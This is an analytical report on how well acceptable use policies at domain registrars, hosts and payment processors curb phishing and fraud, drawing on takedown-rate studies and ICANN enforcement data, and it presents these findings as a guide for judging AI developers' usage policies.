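# How well acceptable use policies have controlled misuse of cloud, payment and domain-name services, and what this predicts for AI

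## What is an acceptable use policy, and how is it meant to stop misuse?

An acceptable use policy is the part of a service's terms that lists forbidden uses and lets the provider suspend or end service to a customer who breaks the rules. Companies that sell domain names, web hosting, cloud computing and payment processing have such policies, and customers accept them when they sign up. These companies sell general-purpose infrastructure, which lawful and unlawful customers use in the same way. An honest shoe shop and a fraudulent one both need a web address, a server and a way to take cards, and their orders look much alike at the moment of sale. So the provider sells to nearly anyone and uses the policy to remove customers who turn out to do harm. AI developers have since adopted similar rules, usually called a "usage policy", so the older industries' experience is a guide to what such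 rules can do.

These policies are often short and broadly worded. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, forbids customers to use its services "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" and adds five more items, including spam and attacks on other people's computers. Amazon Registrar (2026), a sister company that sells domain names, bans malware, fraud and phishing (fake pages that collect passwords or card details). It says it "may suspend or terminate your use of the Services" if it decides that a customer has broken the policy. PayPal's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2022) bans activities that "violate any law, statute, ordinance or regulation" and names particular goods, such as narcotics and stolen property. It also lists 18 categories, including gambling and prescription drugs, for which a seller needs PayPal's approval in advance. PayPal therefore checks these sellers before their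 first sale, while the other two policies work only after something has gone wrong.

Because these clauses use the word "may", the provider can act but doesn't have to. The policies also extend beyond the person who signs. Google Cloud's policy applies to resellers as well as direct customers, and forbids them to let any third party misuse the service. A customer can also accept several sets of rules at once. For example, a buyer who accepts GoDaddy's *API Domain Purchase Agreement* also agrees to GoDaddy's general terms and to the policies of whichever company runs the domain ending. A court might not hold the buyer to all of these terms.

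### Origins

The term "acceptable use policy" comes from the research networks that preceded the commercial internet. An early glossary from the National Academies Press defines it as a statement of the kinds of traffic a network accepts, and gives the example of NSFNET, the long-distance network funded by the US National Science Foundation. The foundation was more worried about commercial use than crime. Its draft policy in force from 1988 required that all use support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". An interim version of June 1990 changed the purpose to research and education, according to a workshop report quoted in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a message on an internet history mailing list.

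The February 1992 version survives in full because a network engineer converted it to plain text and posted it to a mailing list (Partan, *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, 1992). It has eleven numbered points. It allows researchers' announcements of new products for use in research, "but not advertising of any kind". It prohibits paid consulting, the sale of tickets to sports events and extensive private business. It includes no penalties and no procedure for cutting anyone off. It covers only the backbone, and the foundation wrote that it expected connecting networks to write their own policies.

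That last expectation came true, and each layer of the internet still has its own policy. But NSFNET allowed only the purposes on its list, whereas a commercial provider allows everything its list does not forbid. The provider, or whoever complains to it, therefore has to find the bad uses.

### Who sells what

A registry keeps the master database for a domain ending such as .com, and registrars sell names in it to the public. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, has contracts with registries and registrars. When someone orders a name, the registrar checks that it is available and asks the registry to add it, according to ICANN's glossary. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* lists more than a thousand accredited registrars, many of which also sell through unaccredited resellers. The registrar stays responsible for names that its resellers sell, although it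 may not know who the end customer is. Privacy services also keep the owner's contact details out of the public directory, and Amazon Registrar switches such a service on automatically.

A domain name only points to a site. A host rents out the server that stores the site's files. Many sites also use a content delivery network, which relays traffic through its own machines to speed up the site and shield it from attack. Outsiders then see the network's address instead of the host's. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* explains that most complaints it receives concern sites that it relays but does not host. It cannot delete those sites' files, so it forwards the complaint to the site's operator and host, and tells the host which server to look at. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in describing its role this way, but it is right that it cannot remove the files. If it drops a customer,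 the site loses the added speed and protection, but its files stay on the host's server.

The chain for card payments has four parties, which Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) lists as the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the bank that gave the shopper the card) and the acquirer (the bank that gives the merchant a card account). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them and sets the rules. In some other networks, one company both issues the card and processes the payment, as the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* notes. Unlike a host or registrar, an acquirer is liable for its merchants' actions under the rules in Visa (2024). Each merchant's contract must also recognise Visa's right to limit or end that contract.

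A fraudulent online shop might advertise branded trainers at 70 per cent off, take card payments and ship nothing. Its owner would buy a domain name from a reseller, rent a server, put a content delivery network in front of it and open a merchant account as a shoe retailer.

| Company | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The contact details and payment that the owner supplied | The owner's account, and the name by way of the registrar |
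| Registrar | The name, its registration record and any complaints | The name, so that shoppers who follow it no longer reach the site |
| Registry | Every name under its ending, and which registrar sold it | The name, for the same effect |
| Host | The files, the server's traffic and the paying account | The site, until the owner uploads a copy elsewhere |
| Content delivery network | Traffic between shoppers and the site, and the host's address | Its own relay and protection |
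| Acquirer | The merchant's application, its sales and its disputed payments | The shop's card account |
| Card network | Payments and disputes across many acquirers | The card account, by way of the acquirer |

None of these companies sees the whole fraud. The host has the pages, but they look like those of a real shop. The registrar has a name and an email address. The acquirer gets evidence that the shop ships nothing, but only after shoppers have waited for their shoes and disputed the charge with their banks. A phishing page is easier to recognise, since anyone who opens it can see that it imitates a bank.

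Registries differ in what they forbid and in when they can hold or cancel a name. Google Registry bans phishing, malware and the use of stolen payment details to register names. The .com terms that Amazon Registrar passes on to buyers let the registry hold or cancel a name to ensure technical compliance, correct mistakes or deal with unpaid fees.

### From rule to effect

A ban on fraud stops the trainer shop only if five things happen. A shopper, a security company or the provider's own software has to detect the shop. The provider then has to tie the report to a customer, which is harder if the customer goes through a reseller or a relay. An employee or an automated system has to judge that the shop breaks the policy. The provider has to act while the shop is still taking money. Finally, the owner must not reopen the shop.

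Providers sometimes cut off customers without proving misuse. Namecheap's *Why has my domain been suspended?* lists phishing, fraud and malware among the reasons for suspension, but the registrar also halts service when a customer doesn't answer its request for information.

If each step is a share of the cases that survived the step before, the effect of the rule is their product:

share stopped = noticed × tied to a customer × judged a breach × acted on in time × not back

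As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that people notice 60 per cent of all fraudulent shops. The provider links 95 per cent of those to a customer, judges 92 per cent of the linked shops to be in breach, and acts in time on 80 per cent of the shops in breach. It therefore acts in time on about 70 per cent of the shops noticed. Half of the owners of those shops are not back within a month, so the share of all fraudulent shops that stay closed is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. Out of 1,000 shops, 400 go unnoticed, 180 are noticed but escape timely action, 210 return and 210 stay closed. The provider could truthfully report that it acts in time on 70 per cent of the shops that come to its notice, while 79 per cent of all the shops carry on or come back.

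Preventing every return would raise the product most, from 0.21 to 0.42. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.35, and perfect handling of reports would raise it to 0.30. However, "not back" needs a definition, because a host may count an owner as gone who has only moved to a competitor, which leaves shoppers no safer.

Multiplying figures from separate studies is risky because in practice the steps are not independent. If half of the 1,000 shops belong to careless owners, with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three steps, and half to careful owners, with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the averages are still 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. But the provider now stops 324 of the 500 careless shops and only 15 of the 500 careful ones, or 34 per cent of the total instead of 21 per cent. Dependence can also lower the figure, for instance if the most visible offenders are customers the provider is reluctant to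 lose.

### Replacement cost

Whether an owner returns depends largely on replacement cost, the money and time that a banned customer needs to get an equivalent service again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trainer shop clears 500 dollars a day and that a new name and server cost 50 dollars, including the owner's time. The shop earns that back in 2.4 hours. A host that removes it after a full day has acted quickly by most standards, but the owner is still 450 dollars ahead and has reason to continue. If the owner instead had to spend 5,000 dollars on a new card account, the shop would need ten days of trading to break even, and removal within a week would make the business lose money. Deterrence therefore depends on both the speed of removal and the cost of replacement, and when replacement is nearly free, removal has to be extremely fast to deter the owner.

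Research on spam supports this idea. *Click Trajectories*, a study presented in Savage (2013), followed the links in spam email from August to October 2010, covering 968 million web addresses on 17 million domains. The researchers also placed hundreds of orders for the advertised goods, using a different card number for each, to learn which companies the sellers depended on. Savage described most of the sellers' resources as "cheap and plentiful", costing less to replace than the expected profit. By this reasoning, it is better to target the resource that affects profit most and costs most to switch. The finding is based on 2010 prices, but the comparison between cost and profit applies to any service that a banned customer can buy again.

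### Three aims

Whether a policy "works" can be judged against any of three aims. One is to remove misuse that has already begun, and the product of shares above measures only this. Another is to deter misuse before it begins. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), argues that restrictions can do this even without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. That is plausible for a firm with lawyers and a reputation, but much less so for the owner of the trainer shop, who is already breaking the criminal law and has no reason to fear a contract more. Deterrence is also hard to measure, since a count of takedowns leaves out everyone who never tried. Measuring it requires a comparison with a similar service, or with the same service before the rule existed.

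The remaining aim is to limit the provider's own liability. Amazon Registrar tells people who complain that the domain owner is "solely responsible" for all content on the domain, and its .com terms require the buyer to cover the costs of any claim arising from the registration. Klyman likewise describes AI developers as shielding themselves from liability for misuse of their models. Such a clause can protect a provider that never suspends anyone, so its presence is not evidence that the provider enforces the rest of the policy. It is most useful against customers who have money and can be found, which seldom describes fraudsters who signed up under false names.

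## What share of abusive domain names is taken down, and how fast?

Outsiders can check the suspension of a domain name more easily than the closure of a server or a card account. A registrar suspends a name by giving it a status called clientHold, and a registry does the same with serverHold. Either status stops the name from working and takes it out of the zone file, the registry's list of active names. Several groups have used such records to calculate a takedown rate, the share of a stated set of abusive domains that someone disables within a stated time:

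takedown rate = domains in the set that a counted party disabled in time ÷ all domains in the set

Published takedown rates for recent years range from 7 to 94 per cent. Much of the spread comes from differences in which domains are included, when timing starts, how long it continues, and whose action counts as a takedown.

### Phishing and malware reports

The DNS Research Federation (2025) tracked about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025. The reports came from blocklists, which security companies compile to filter harmful traffic. The Federation measured response time from when a list added the address, and counted only steps by a registry or registrar that stopped the name from working, such as a hold or a deletion. The share of reports that led to such a step within 24 hours rose from an average of 13 per cent to 20 per cent, and the share within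 seven days rose from 20 per cent to about 55 per cent.

Registries made 64 per cent of the first-day takedowns, although registrars deal with the customer. Registrars overtook them only at the 90-day mark, with 56 per cent. The Federation concludes that registrars make most takedowns, but only the 90-day figure supports this.

The Federation removed duplicate reports only within a single day, so a domain reported on several days counts several times. The 24-hour rate is therefore the share of reports that led to action within 24 hours, which can be well below the share of domains taken down that quickly. Suppose a registrar suspends one phishing domain on the day it is first reported, and another on the fifth day, after five daily reports. Half of the domains went down within 24 hours of their first report, but only two of the six reports (the one about the first domain and the last one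 about the second) led to action within 24 hours, a rate of 33 per cent. The Federation chose this method to capture registrars that act only after repeated reports.

The NetBeacon Institute, which the .org registry created and runs, reports much higher rates. Its monthly averages are between 80 and 90 per cent, according to the Federation. NetBeacon counts each domain once in a 30-day period and allows the full 30 days for action by a registrar, registry, host or anyone else. The institute explains in *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026) that its partner, KOR Labs, rechecks each domain at intervals of up to 12 hours for changes to the name's records, its status and the page itself.

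However, a page can disappear without any enforcement. NetBeacon acknowledges that an error message may mean that the host closed the account, or only that the site blocks visitors from the checker's location. Criminals may also be moving quickly from one domain to the next, which can raise the measured takedown rate even if nobody acted against them.

The highest published figure is 94 per cent. The Dutch registry SIDN reports in *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* that the share of abuse reports leading to successful intervention rose from 84 to 94 per cent by the end of 2024, after ICANN changed its contracts in April. GoDaddy Corporate Domains (2025) cites NetBeacon for a rate above 90 per cent from August to November 2024, so the 94 per cent probably also comes from NetBeacon. If so, it includes action by hosting providers and counts action taken up to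 a month later.

NetBeacon's newest material, from June 2026, helps to explain the gap between its rates and the Federation's. The institute runs a second check that counts only domain-level action and stops after seven days. It estimates that later action and changes to content raise the rate by about 30 per cent. Without them, a rate of 85 per cent would fall to 55 per cent if the estimate is in percentage points, or to about 65 per cent if it is a proportion. Both results are rough, but they are much nearer to the Federation's seven-day figure. NetBeacon also plans to publish mitigation rates and median times, and to withhold fewer company names.

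Neither organisation counts the time before a domain appears on a blocklist. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), which covers 1.16 million attack domains, the median domain was 60 days old when a security service first saw it. The services saw 7.4 per cent of the domains within a day of registration and 29.9 per cent within a week. Some of the others had been idle, because criminals let domains age to make them look more trustworthy, so the 60-day median does not measure how long a typical domain did harm unnoticed.

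*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Sommese, Jonker and colleagues, 2025) found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. Squatted domains, which imitate a real site's name, lasted 23 days. The Federation's average was nine days. These averages exclude domains that were never taken down.

### Domains outside the count

Interisle (2026), a consulting firm, started from domain sales instead of reports of abuse. It counted 84,961,989 generic domains created in 2025, which are names with endings such as .com and .top that do not belong to a country. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them, or 10 per cent, had appeared on blocklists. Interisle judged that criminals had registered about 98 per cent of these, and that the rest belonged to legitimate sites that had been hacked.

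The 10 per cent measures abuse, not takedowns, but it shows that the high takedown rates may cover only a small set of domains. NetBeacon's four sources listed 375,311 distinct domains in 2025, while Interisle's eight sources listed 14.9 million, almost forty times as many. Part of the difference arises because Interisle's sources also include scam sites and domains found in spam, while NetBeacon counts only phishing and malware. But for phishing alone, Interisle still found 299,369 domains in November 2025, compared with NetBeacon's 28,076.

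A registrar can suspend most of the domains that people complain about even while most of its new customers are criminals. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reported that in April 2026 it received complaints about 10,314 domains and suspended 8,160 of them (79.1 per cent), with an average response time of two days. Interisle found that 87.6 per cent of the 180,404 generic domains NiceNIC sold in 2025 had appeared on blocklists, the highest share of any registrar in its ranking. The two figures cover different periods, and the suspension figure is NiceNIC's own.

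Blocklists also miss domains. In 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had found on the network of Funnull, a company under US sanctions that serves online scammers. Only 56.6 per cent of them appeared on the blocklists Interisle follows, before or after the FBI published them.

In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* (2025), Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN's research office looked across the whole market for domains registered in batches. They had data on 16.6 million generic domains created in the first quarter of 2025. They sorted the domains by registrar and by name server (the machine that tells browsers where a site is), then grouped names created within about five seconds of one another. They kept batches of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names had a similar form. These batches contained 16 per cent of all new domains. One registrar compared a sample of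 batches with its account records. Small batches in the sample sometimes mixed unrelated customers, but those of ten or more each belonged to a single account holder.

If any domain in a batch was on a blocklist, the researchers treated the rest as probably malicious too. This added 80 per cent to the number of known phishing, malware and botnet domains. They also describe the increase as two extra domains for every three on the lists, which would be 67 per cent. Some of the added domains could be harmless, because advertising networks and brand owners also register domains in batches, but a manual check of a sample of the expanded batches found no errors.

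Interisle projects 16.8 million malicious domains, or 20 per cent of all generic domains created in 2025. It expects late listings to raise its count from 8.5 million to about 10.1 million by the end of 2026, then uses the lower ratio to add two-thirds for domains that the lists miss. This projection is much less certain than the 10 per cent figure for listed domains. The ICANN researchers excluded spam when they derived the ratio, but Interisle applies it to lists that include many domains found in spam. When Interisle itself searched for unlisted neighbours in three domain endings, it found 38, 41 and 63 per cent more domains. Those ratios would give a total of 13.9 to 16.5 million, or 16 to 19 per cent of new registrations. However, the ICANN method could undercount, because it leaves out batches above 1,000 domains and Interisle documents much larger ones.

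### .LOAN and .PINK

Interisle also checked how many of the listed domains under those three endings had left the zone file. The .LOAN ending had about 7,000 names in January 2024 and 132,258 in September 2025. Of these, 76,892 were on blocklists in 2025 and 2026. About 5,541, or 7.2 per cent, left the zone file before their first anniversary, when names that aren't renewed begin to lapse anyway. One batch that came down was 86 names for a phishing campaign about unpaid road tolls.

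Interisle then looked for associated domains, which the same party appears to have registered. These had to share a registrar, hosting and a naming pattern, and to have been created close together in time. Many .LOAN names were plain numbers, and large parts of the sequence from 00001 to 99999 had been sold. Interisle found about 31,800 associated domains that were not on any list, and all of them were still in the zone in September 2025.

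By September 2025, 19,419 .PINK domains had appeared on blocklists, and 3,156 of them (16.3 per cent) had left the zone. None of the 8,795 associated domains had left. Interisle prints an extract of 14 numbered names between 22238.pink and 22322.pink, only seven of which had been identified by blocklists, the FBI or another security company. Phishers targeted users of the messaging service Telegram with another set of 442 .PINK names, all beginning with "teleg". Interisle's sources had listed only 77 of these, and after several months only 34 of the 442 were suspended.

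Interisle chose .LOAN and .PINK because they had grown abnormally fast, so their takedown rates may be lower than average. It picked the third ending, .GIFT, at random from small endings with no history of abuse. In .GIFT, 49 of 528 listed domains (9 per cent) had gone, and none of 332 associated domains had. This result makes it less likely that only the worst endings have low takedown rates, though all three endings had the same major customer, Funnull.

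The finding that no associated domain had been removed is weaker than it looks, because the search would have missed any that a registrar suspended in the spring. Interisle looked for these domains in zone files from 30 July and 2 September 2025, and a suspended name drops out of the zone file. Even so, some 40,000 domains with clear links to listed ones were still active, so registrars and registries had at best searched these batches incompletely. Hosts may also have closed some of the sites while the names remained active, which the zone files would not show.

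### A hundred imaginary domains

An invented example shows how these rates can all be true at once. Suppose criminals register 100 domains. Broad blocklists list 60 of them and miss the other 40, which were registered in the same batches, matching the three-to-two ratio. Narrower phishing and malware feeds list 20 of the 60. (The real proportion is far smaller, but 20 keeps the numbers whole.) Registrars and registries suspend 4 of the 20 within a day and a total of 11 within a week. Hosts remove the pages of another 6 within a month, and nobody acts on the rest.

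| Set of domains | Action counted | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the narrow feeds | Registry or registrar, within 24 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 20 in the narrow feeds | Registry or registrar, within seven days | 11 | 55% |
| 20 in the narrow feeds | Anyone, within 30 days | 17 | 85% |
| 60 on the broad lists | Registry or registrar, at any time | 11 | 18% |
| 40 unlisted neighbours | Registry or registrar, at any time | 0 | 0% |
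| All 100 | Anyone, at any time | 17 | 17% |

A trade association could correctly quote 85 per cent and a critic 18 per cent for the same 100 domains. The last row is closest to what a potential victim would want to know, but no study has measured it because nobody has a complete list of abusive domains.

The example assumes that registrars act only on domains in the narrow feeds. If they also suspended 20 of the other 40 listed domains, the fourth rate would be 31 out of 60, or 52 per cent. The low rates in .LOAN, .PINK and .GIFT therefore suggest that registrars and registries seldom acted on the broader listings, at least for those endings.

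Harm can also grow while the takedown rate stays constant. In its *Domain Reputation Updates*, the blocklist company Spamhaus counted 3.37 million malicious and suspicious domains over six months, an increase of 56.6 per cent. If registrars were removing 55 per cent of abusive domains within a week, they would need to raise that share to 71 per cent after such an increase to keep the number of remaining abusive domains level.

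### Does a listing justify suspension?

These comparisons assume that a blocklisted domain should be taken down. Christian Dawson, who heads the i2Coalition, a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, disputes this in *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* (2026). He argues that blocklists exist for quick decisions that are easy to reverse. An email provider can block a domain on moderate suspicion because a mistake does little harm and the provider can quickly correct it. Suspending a domain cuts off every website and mailbox that uses it, and the owner may suffer lasting damage before anyone lifts the suspension.

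Dawson therefore thinks a registrar needs better evidence. It has to know that the owner is responsible, rather than an intruder or one of thousands of users to whom the owner has given subdomains, and it has to decide that suspension is proportionate. Dawson adds that many listings fall outside the definition of DNS abuse in ICANN's contracts (phishing, malware, botnets, pharming, and spam that delivers any of these), and that a count of listings doesn't reflect what hosts and others have already done about the problem.

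Interisle's Greg Aaron and a co-author replied in July 2026. In *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, Aaron denies that Interisle ever called for automatic suspension of listed domains. He says its tables of malicious registrations leave out hacked sites, so suspending the remaining domains would harm only criminals. He adds that scam sites may fall outside ICANN's definition, but they are illegal and cost victims large sums. More broadly, he objects to judging the industry by the speed of its takedowns, because takedown usually begins after someone has lost money and the registrar keeps the criminal's fee either way. He would rather have registrars sell fewer domains to criminals.

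Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Dawson speaks for companies that would bear the cost of stricter duties, and Interisle's sponsors include Spamhaus and SURBL, which supply most of its listings. Interisle says its sponsors did not influence its findings.

Dawson's argument is sound for individual domains. One of Interisle's main tests for a malicious registration is whether a blocklist named the domain within 90 days of its creation. An honest company's new domain would meet this test if a blocklist named it by mistake. Interisle chose lists with low error rates, but even a small error rate across 8.5 million domains could affect many owners. A registrar that suspended domains on the basis of a listing alone could not tell those owners from criminals. The 7.2 per cent figure for .LOAN therefore does not measure how often registrars did their duty.

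His argument is less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap. He attributes the difference between Interisle's and NetBeacon's totals to their definitions, yet Interisle found more than ten times as many domains for phishing alone. Suspending the thousands of consecutively numbered domains in .LOAN also seems unlikely to have cut off innocent mailboxes. A blocklist entry for one of them could at least have led the registrar to check the account's payment details and internet addresses, which neither Interisle nor a blocklist company can see.

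### The first hours

A takedown helps only the people who would have been caught later, and for phishing that number falls quickly. The DNS Research Federation, drawing on earlier research, says most phishing and malware attacks last no more than 24 hours, and sometimes only two, before the attackers dismantle their own sites. Spamhaus describes criminals who register and discard hundreds of domains a day. Huntress, which sells security services, reports in its *2026 Cyber Threat Report* that the median user who falls for a phishing message clicks the link and enters information in less than 60 seconds. That figure covers the time from the message to the mistake, not how victims are spread over the life of a site. But if a criminal sends all the messages at once, most victims will have been caught soon after they check their email.

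A simple model shows what this does to the value of a takedown. Suppose that a phishing page finds half of its remaining victims every six hours. The share still to come after *t* hours is then

share still to come = 2^(−t/6)

Two hours after a page opens, 79 per cent of its victims are still to come. The share falls to 6 per cent after 24 hours and almost zero after seven days. The Federation's latest rates can be modelled as registrars and registries suspending 20 per cent of the domains at 24 hours and another 35 per cent at the end of the week. That would spare about 1 per cent of all victims, even on the favourable assumption that every page is added to a blocklist the moment it opens. Suspending half of the domains after two hours would spare 40 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for suspending all of them after 24 hours.

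The result depends heavily on the kind of fraud. A fake investment site or a shop that never delivers may defraud people for weeks. If such a site takes three days to reach half of its remaining victims, the same takedown rates spare about 23 per cent of them. A seven-day rate is therefore a fair measure of action against fake shops but a poor one of action against phishing. Blocklists also protect people directly, because browsers and email providers use them to block domains once they are listed, even if the registrar has not yet acted.

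Takedowns usually come late, but associated domains can be suspended in time because criminals may not have used them yet. Cheadle and colleagues describe a batch of malware domains, with names such as 26-gg123.sbs, that were all registered on 2 January 2025. One appeared on a blocklist that day. Of the other nine they show, seven were listed between 3 and 8 January and two never were. A registrar that had checked the whole batch after the first report could have suspended all of them within a day. Cheadle and colleagues calculated that, across the study, such checks could have flagged 23,000 of 102,000 malicious domains in batches before a blocklist did. Their calculation assumes instant access to registration data. ICANN's copy is one to seven days old, but the registrar that sold the names has the data at once.

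## Have binding duties on domain sellers reduced abuse?

No ICANN contract yet requires a registrar to check the rest of a batch in this way. Until April 2024, the contracts did not clearly require registrars to stop abuse even on a reported domain. Registrars had to investigate and respond to reports, but one that did so and left a phishing page running could argue that it had complied. In its *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025), ICANN describes duties to mitigate abuse as "previously absent" from its contracts with both registrars and registries.

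The companies voted on the new duties themselves. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN (the GAC), reports that 80 per cent of the registries' votes and 94 per cent of the registrars' were in favour. The amendments took effect on 5 April 2024.

### What the amended contracts require

Every ICANN-accredited registrar signs the Registrar Accreditation Agreement. Under Section 3.18.2, a registrar that has "actionable evidence" that someone is using one of its domains for DNS abuse must promptly take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. In practice, actionable evidence means evidence good enough for the registrar to judge whether the abuse is real, such as the address and a screenshot of a phishing page. The contract sets no deadline in hours or days, and the right step depends on the case. A registrar would normally suspend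 a domain that a phisher bought, but it might ask the owner of a hacked site to clean it up. Registries have a similar duty, which they can meet by acting themselves or by passing the evidence to the registrar.

ICANN enforces these duties in two stages. It begins with private inquiries and sends an escalated notice if a problem is urgent. If these fail, it publishes a notice of breach. If the registrar still does not fix the problem, ICANN can suspend its right to sell new domains and eventually terminate its accreditation. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) lists 3,919 enforcement actions under all of its rules between April 2024 and December 2025, and only 22 public breach notices.

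### Two years of enforcement

ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the new duties in their first two years and resolved more than 480. These led to action against more than 25,000 abusive domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, which relays ICANN's announcement of June 2026. By December 2025, ICANN had issued four breach notices under these duties. In January 2026 it issued another breach notice over reports of investment and cryptocurrency fraud on nearly 20,000 domains, but had to rely on a different clause.

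ICANN's monthly dashboard (2026) shows that from June 2025 to May 2026, ICANN received 11,486 complaints about phishing at registrars and sent 203 first notices, fewer than two for every 100 complaints. It closed 9,928 phishing complaints without contacting the registrar. In 45 per cent of these, the domain was already suspended, and in 41 per cent there was no evidence that anyone had first reported the abuse to the registrar or registry. About half of the closures fell in May 2026, so both percentages largely reflect one burst of complaints.

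ICANN followed the 203 first notices with 40 second notices and 6 third notices. It also sent 18 escalated notices and one breach notice over phishing, but did not suspend or terminate any registrar under the new duties. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) records termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, but the dashboard lists none for DNS abuse, so these must have been for other breaches.

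Registrars suspended the domain in 136 (67 per cent) of the 202 phishing cases that ICANN resolved with them that year. In another 44, ICANN accepted that the registrar had no actionable evidence. Across all five types of DNS abuse, registrars suspended the domain in 66 per cent of cases, although a case that involves several types can be counted more than once.

Dividing the 25,000 domains by Interisle's 8.5 million blocklisted ones gives 0.3 per cent, but this does not measure how much of the problem the duties reached. The 25,000 leave out every domain that a registrar suspended without hearing from ICANN, which is how the rule is supposed to work. If all registrars complied perfectly, ICANN would have no cases and the result would be zero. The 8.5 million also include abuse outside the contracts' definition, and they cover one year of sales, while the 25,000 cover two years of enforcement.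 According to the GAC, ICANN's board told governments that its compliance staff see only the abuse that reaches them in cases, so their figures alone cannot measure the effect of the amendments.

The figures show that ICANN's letters usually work. In most of the resolved cases, a domain was still active when ICANN wrote, and the registrar then suspended it. The figures also show that some registrars needed a letter before they would act.

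ICANN's strongest example is .top, a domain ending with years of abuse. Its registry received the first breach notice under the new duties and then built new abuse-detection systems. Within a few months it had acted on more than 450,000 malicious domains, about twenty times the 22,000 that ICANN counted directly in all its cases up to December 2025. In June 2025 ICANN reported a "marked reduction" in abuse under .top but gave no number. Yet Interisle found that 34.6 per cent of the 5.2 million .top domains created in 2025 were malicious and had reached blocklists. Abuse under .top may have been even worse before, and Interisle counts more kinds of abuse than ICANN does. Even so, a registry can satisfy ICANN while criminals still buy at least a third of its new domains.

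It is still unknown whether total abuse is lower than it would have been without the amendments. The DNS Research Federation found that takedown rates rose, but its data begin in September 2024, five months after the duties took effect, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Country-code endings such as .de would make a useful comparison group because ICANN's amendments do not cover them. If takedowns became faster under generic endings but not under country-code ones, the amendments would be a likely cause. However, many registrars sell both kinds and may treat them alike, which would weaken the comparison.

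ICANN has proposed to measure results more directly. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), staff would use abuse indicators to choose which companies to review, then check whether reported domains at those companies stay up for less time over the next two quarters.

### What predicts abuse at a seller

Takedown duties apply after a domain is sold. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, examined the sale itself to find out why phishers prefer some registrars and domain endings. The researchers started with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing feeds listed between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked sites, they kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry disabled within a month. Matching these with daily data on prices and services left 14,474 domains at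 31 registrars.

The researchers also tested the registrars by hand. They tried to open accounts with faulty contact details and to put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping basket. Only two registrars blocked the brand names.

They then counted the phishing domains for 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending, and fitted a regression with 14 features:

expected phishing domains = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)

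Each *x* is a feature, such as the price in dollars or whether hosting is free. Raising *x* by one multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by e^b. For discounts, *b* is 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each dollar of discount is associated with 49 per cent more phishing domains.

| Feature | Coefficient (*b*) | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|---|
| Price lower by one dollar | −0.07 per dollar of price | +6.6% |
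| Discount larger by one dollar | 0.40 | +49% |
| Free web hosting | 0.63 | +88% |
| Automated registration or account creation | 1.60 | +401% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −1.01 | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −1.21 | −70% |

The 49 per cent figure is for advertised discounts, and the estimate for the price itself is much smaller. The study's abstract instead attributes the figure to each dollar off "registration fees", and Interisle repeats this.

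Registrars with an API, which lets a customer's software order domains automatically, had about five times as many phishing domains as those without one, other features being equal. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that this figure is a correlation. Closing an API would therefore not necessarily rid a registrar of four-fifths of its phishers. Registrar size probably distorts the figure, because the 14 features do not include how many domains a registrar sells, and a popular registrar will have more phishing domains for that reason alone.

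Other results also show why these are only associations. Registrars that offered free security certificates had 81 per cent fewer phishing domains, even though phishers have good reason to want a certificate, which makes a fake page look safe. Free hosting was available for only 254 of the 14,474 domains, so the estimate for hosting is based on few cases.

A second model partly addresses the problem by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 harmless ones. In this model, each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3 per cent, and restrictions lowered them by 19 per cent. Price and payment methods made no statistically significant difference. Cheap and convenient services therefore seem to attract honest customers as well as malicious ones. Restrictions went with 63 per cent fewer phishing domains in the first model but only 19 per cent lower odds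 of malice in the second, so restricted sellers probably have fewer honest customers too. This is hard to reconcile with ICANN's statement that restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate buyers.

Nosyk and colleagues also found that the speed of suspension was almost unrelated to where phishers registered domains. ICANN concludes that prevention deters phishers better than takedown does. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems because the study excluded every domain that stayed up for more than a month. In the researchers' test of reporting, the domains they did not report stayed up for an average of 61 minutes after listing, and none lasted a full day. Comparing such fast takedowns cannot show how phishers would respond to a registrar that never acts.

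### A few registrars with much of the abuse

Five registrars (Dynadot, Gname, Namecheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy) sold half of the blocklisted generic domains created in 2025, by Interisle's count. They also sold about 39 per cent of all new generic domains, so their share of blocklisted domains partly reflects their size. The share of each company's own sales that ended up on blocklists is more informative. The figures for Newfold and Tucows cover all the registrars each company owns.

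| Seller | New generic domains, 2025 | Malicious and blocklisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gname | 2.5 million | 40.2% |
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 21.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.0 million | 20.5% |
| Namecheap | 10.2 million | 8.0% |
| GoDaddy | 12.4 million | 4.7% |
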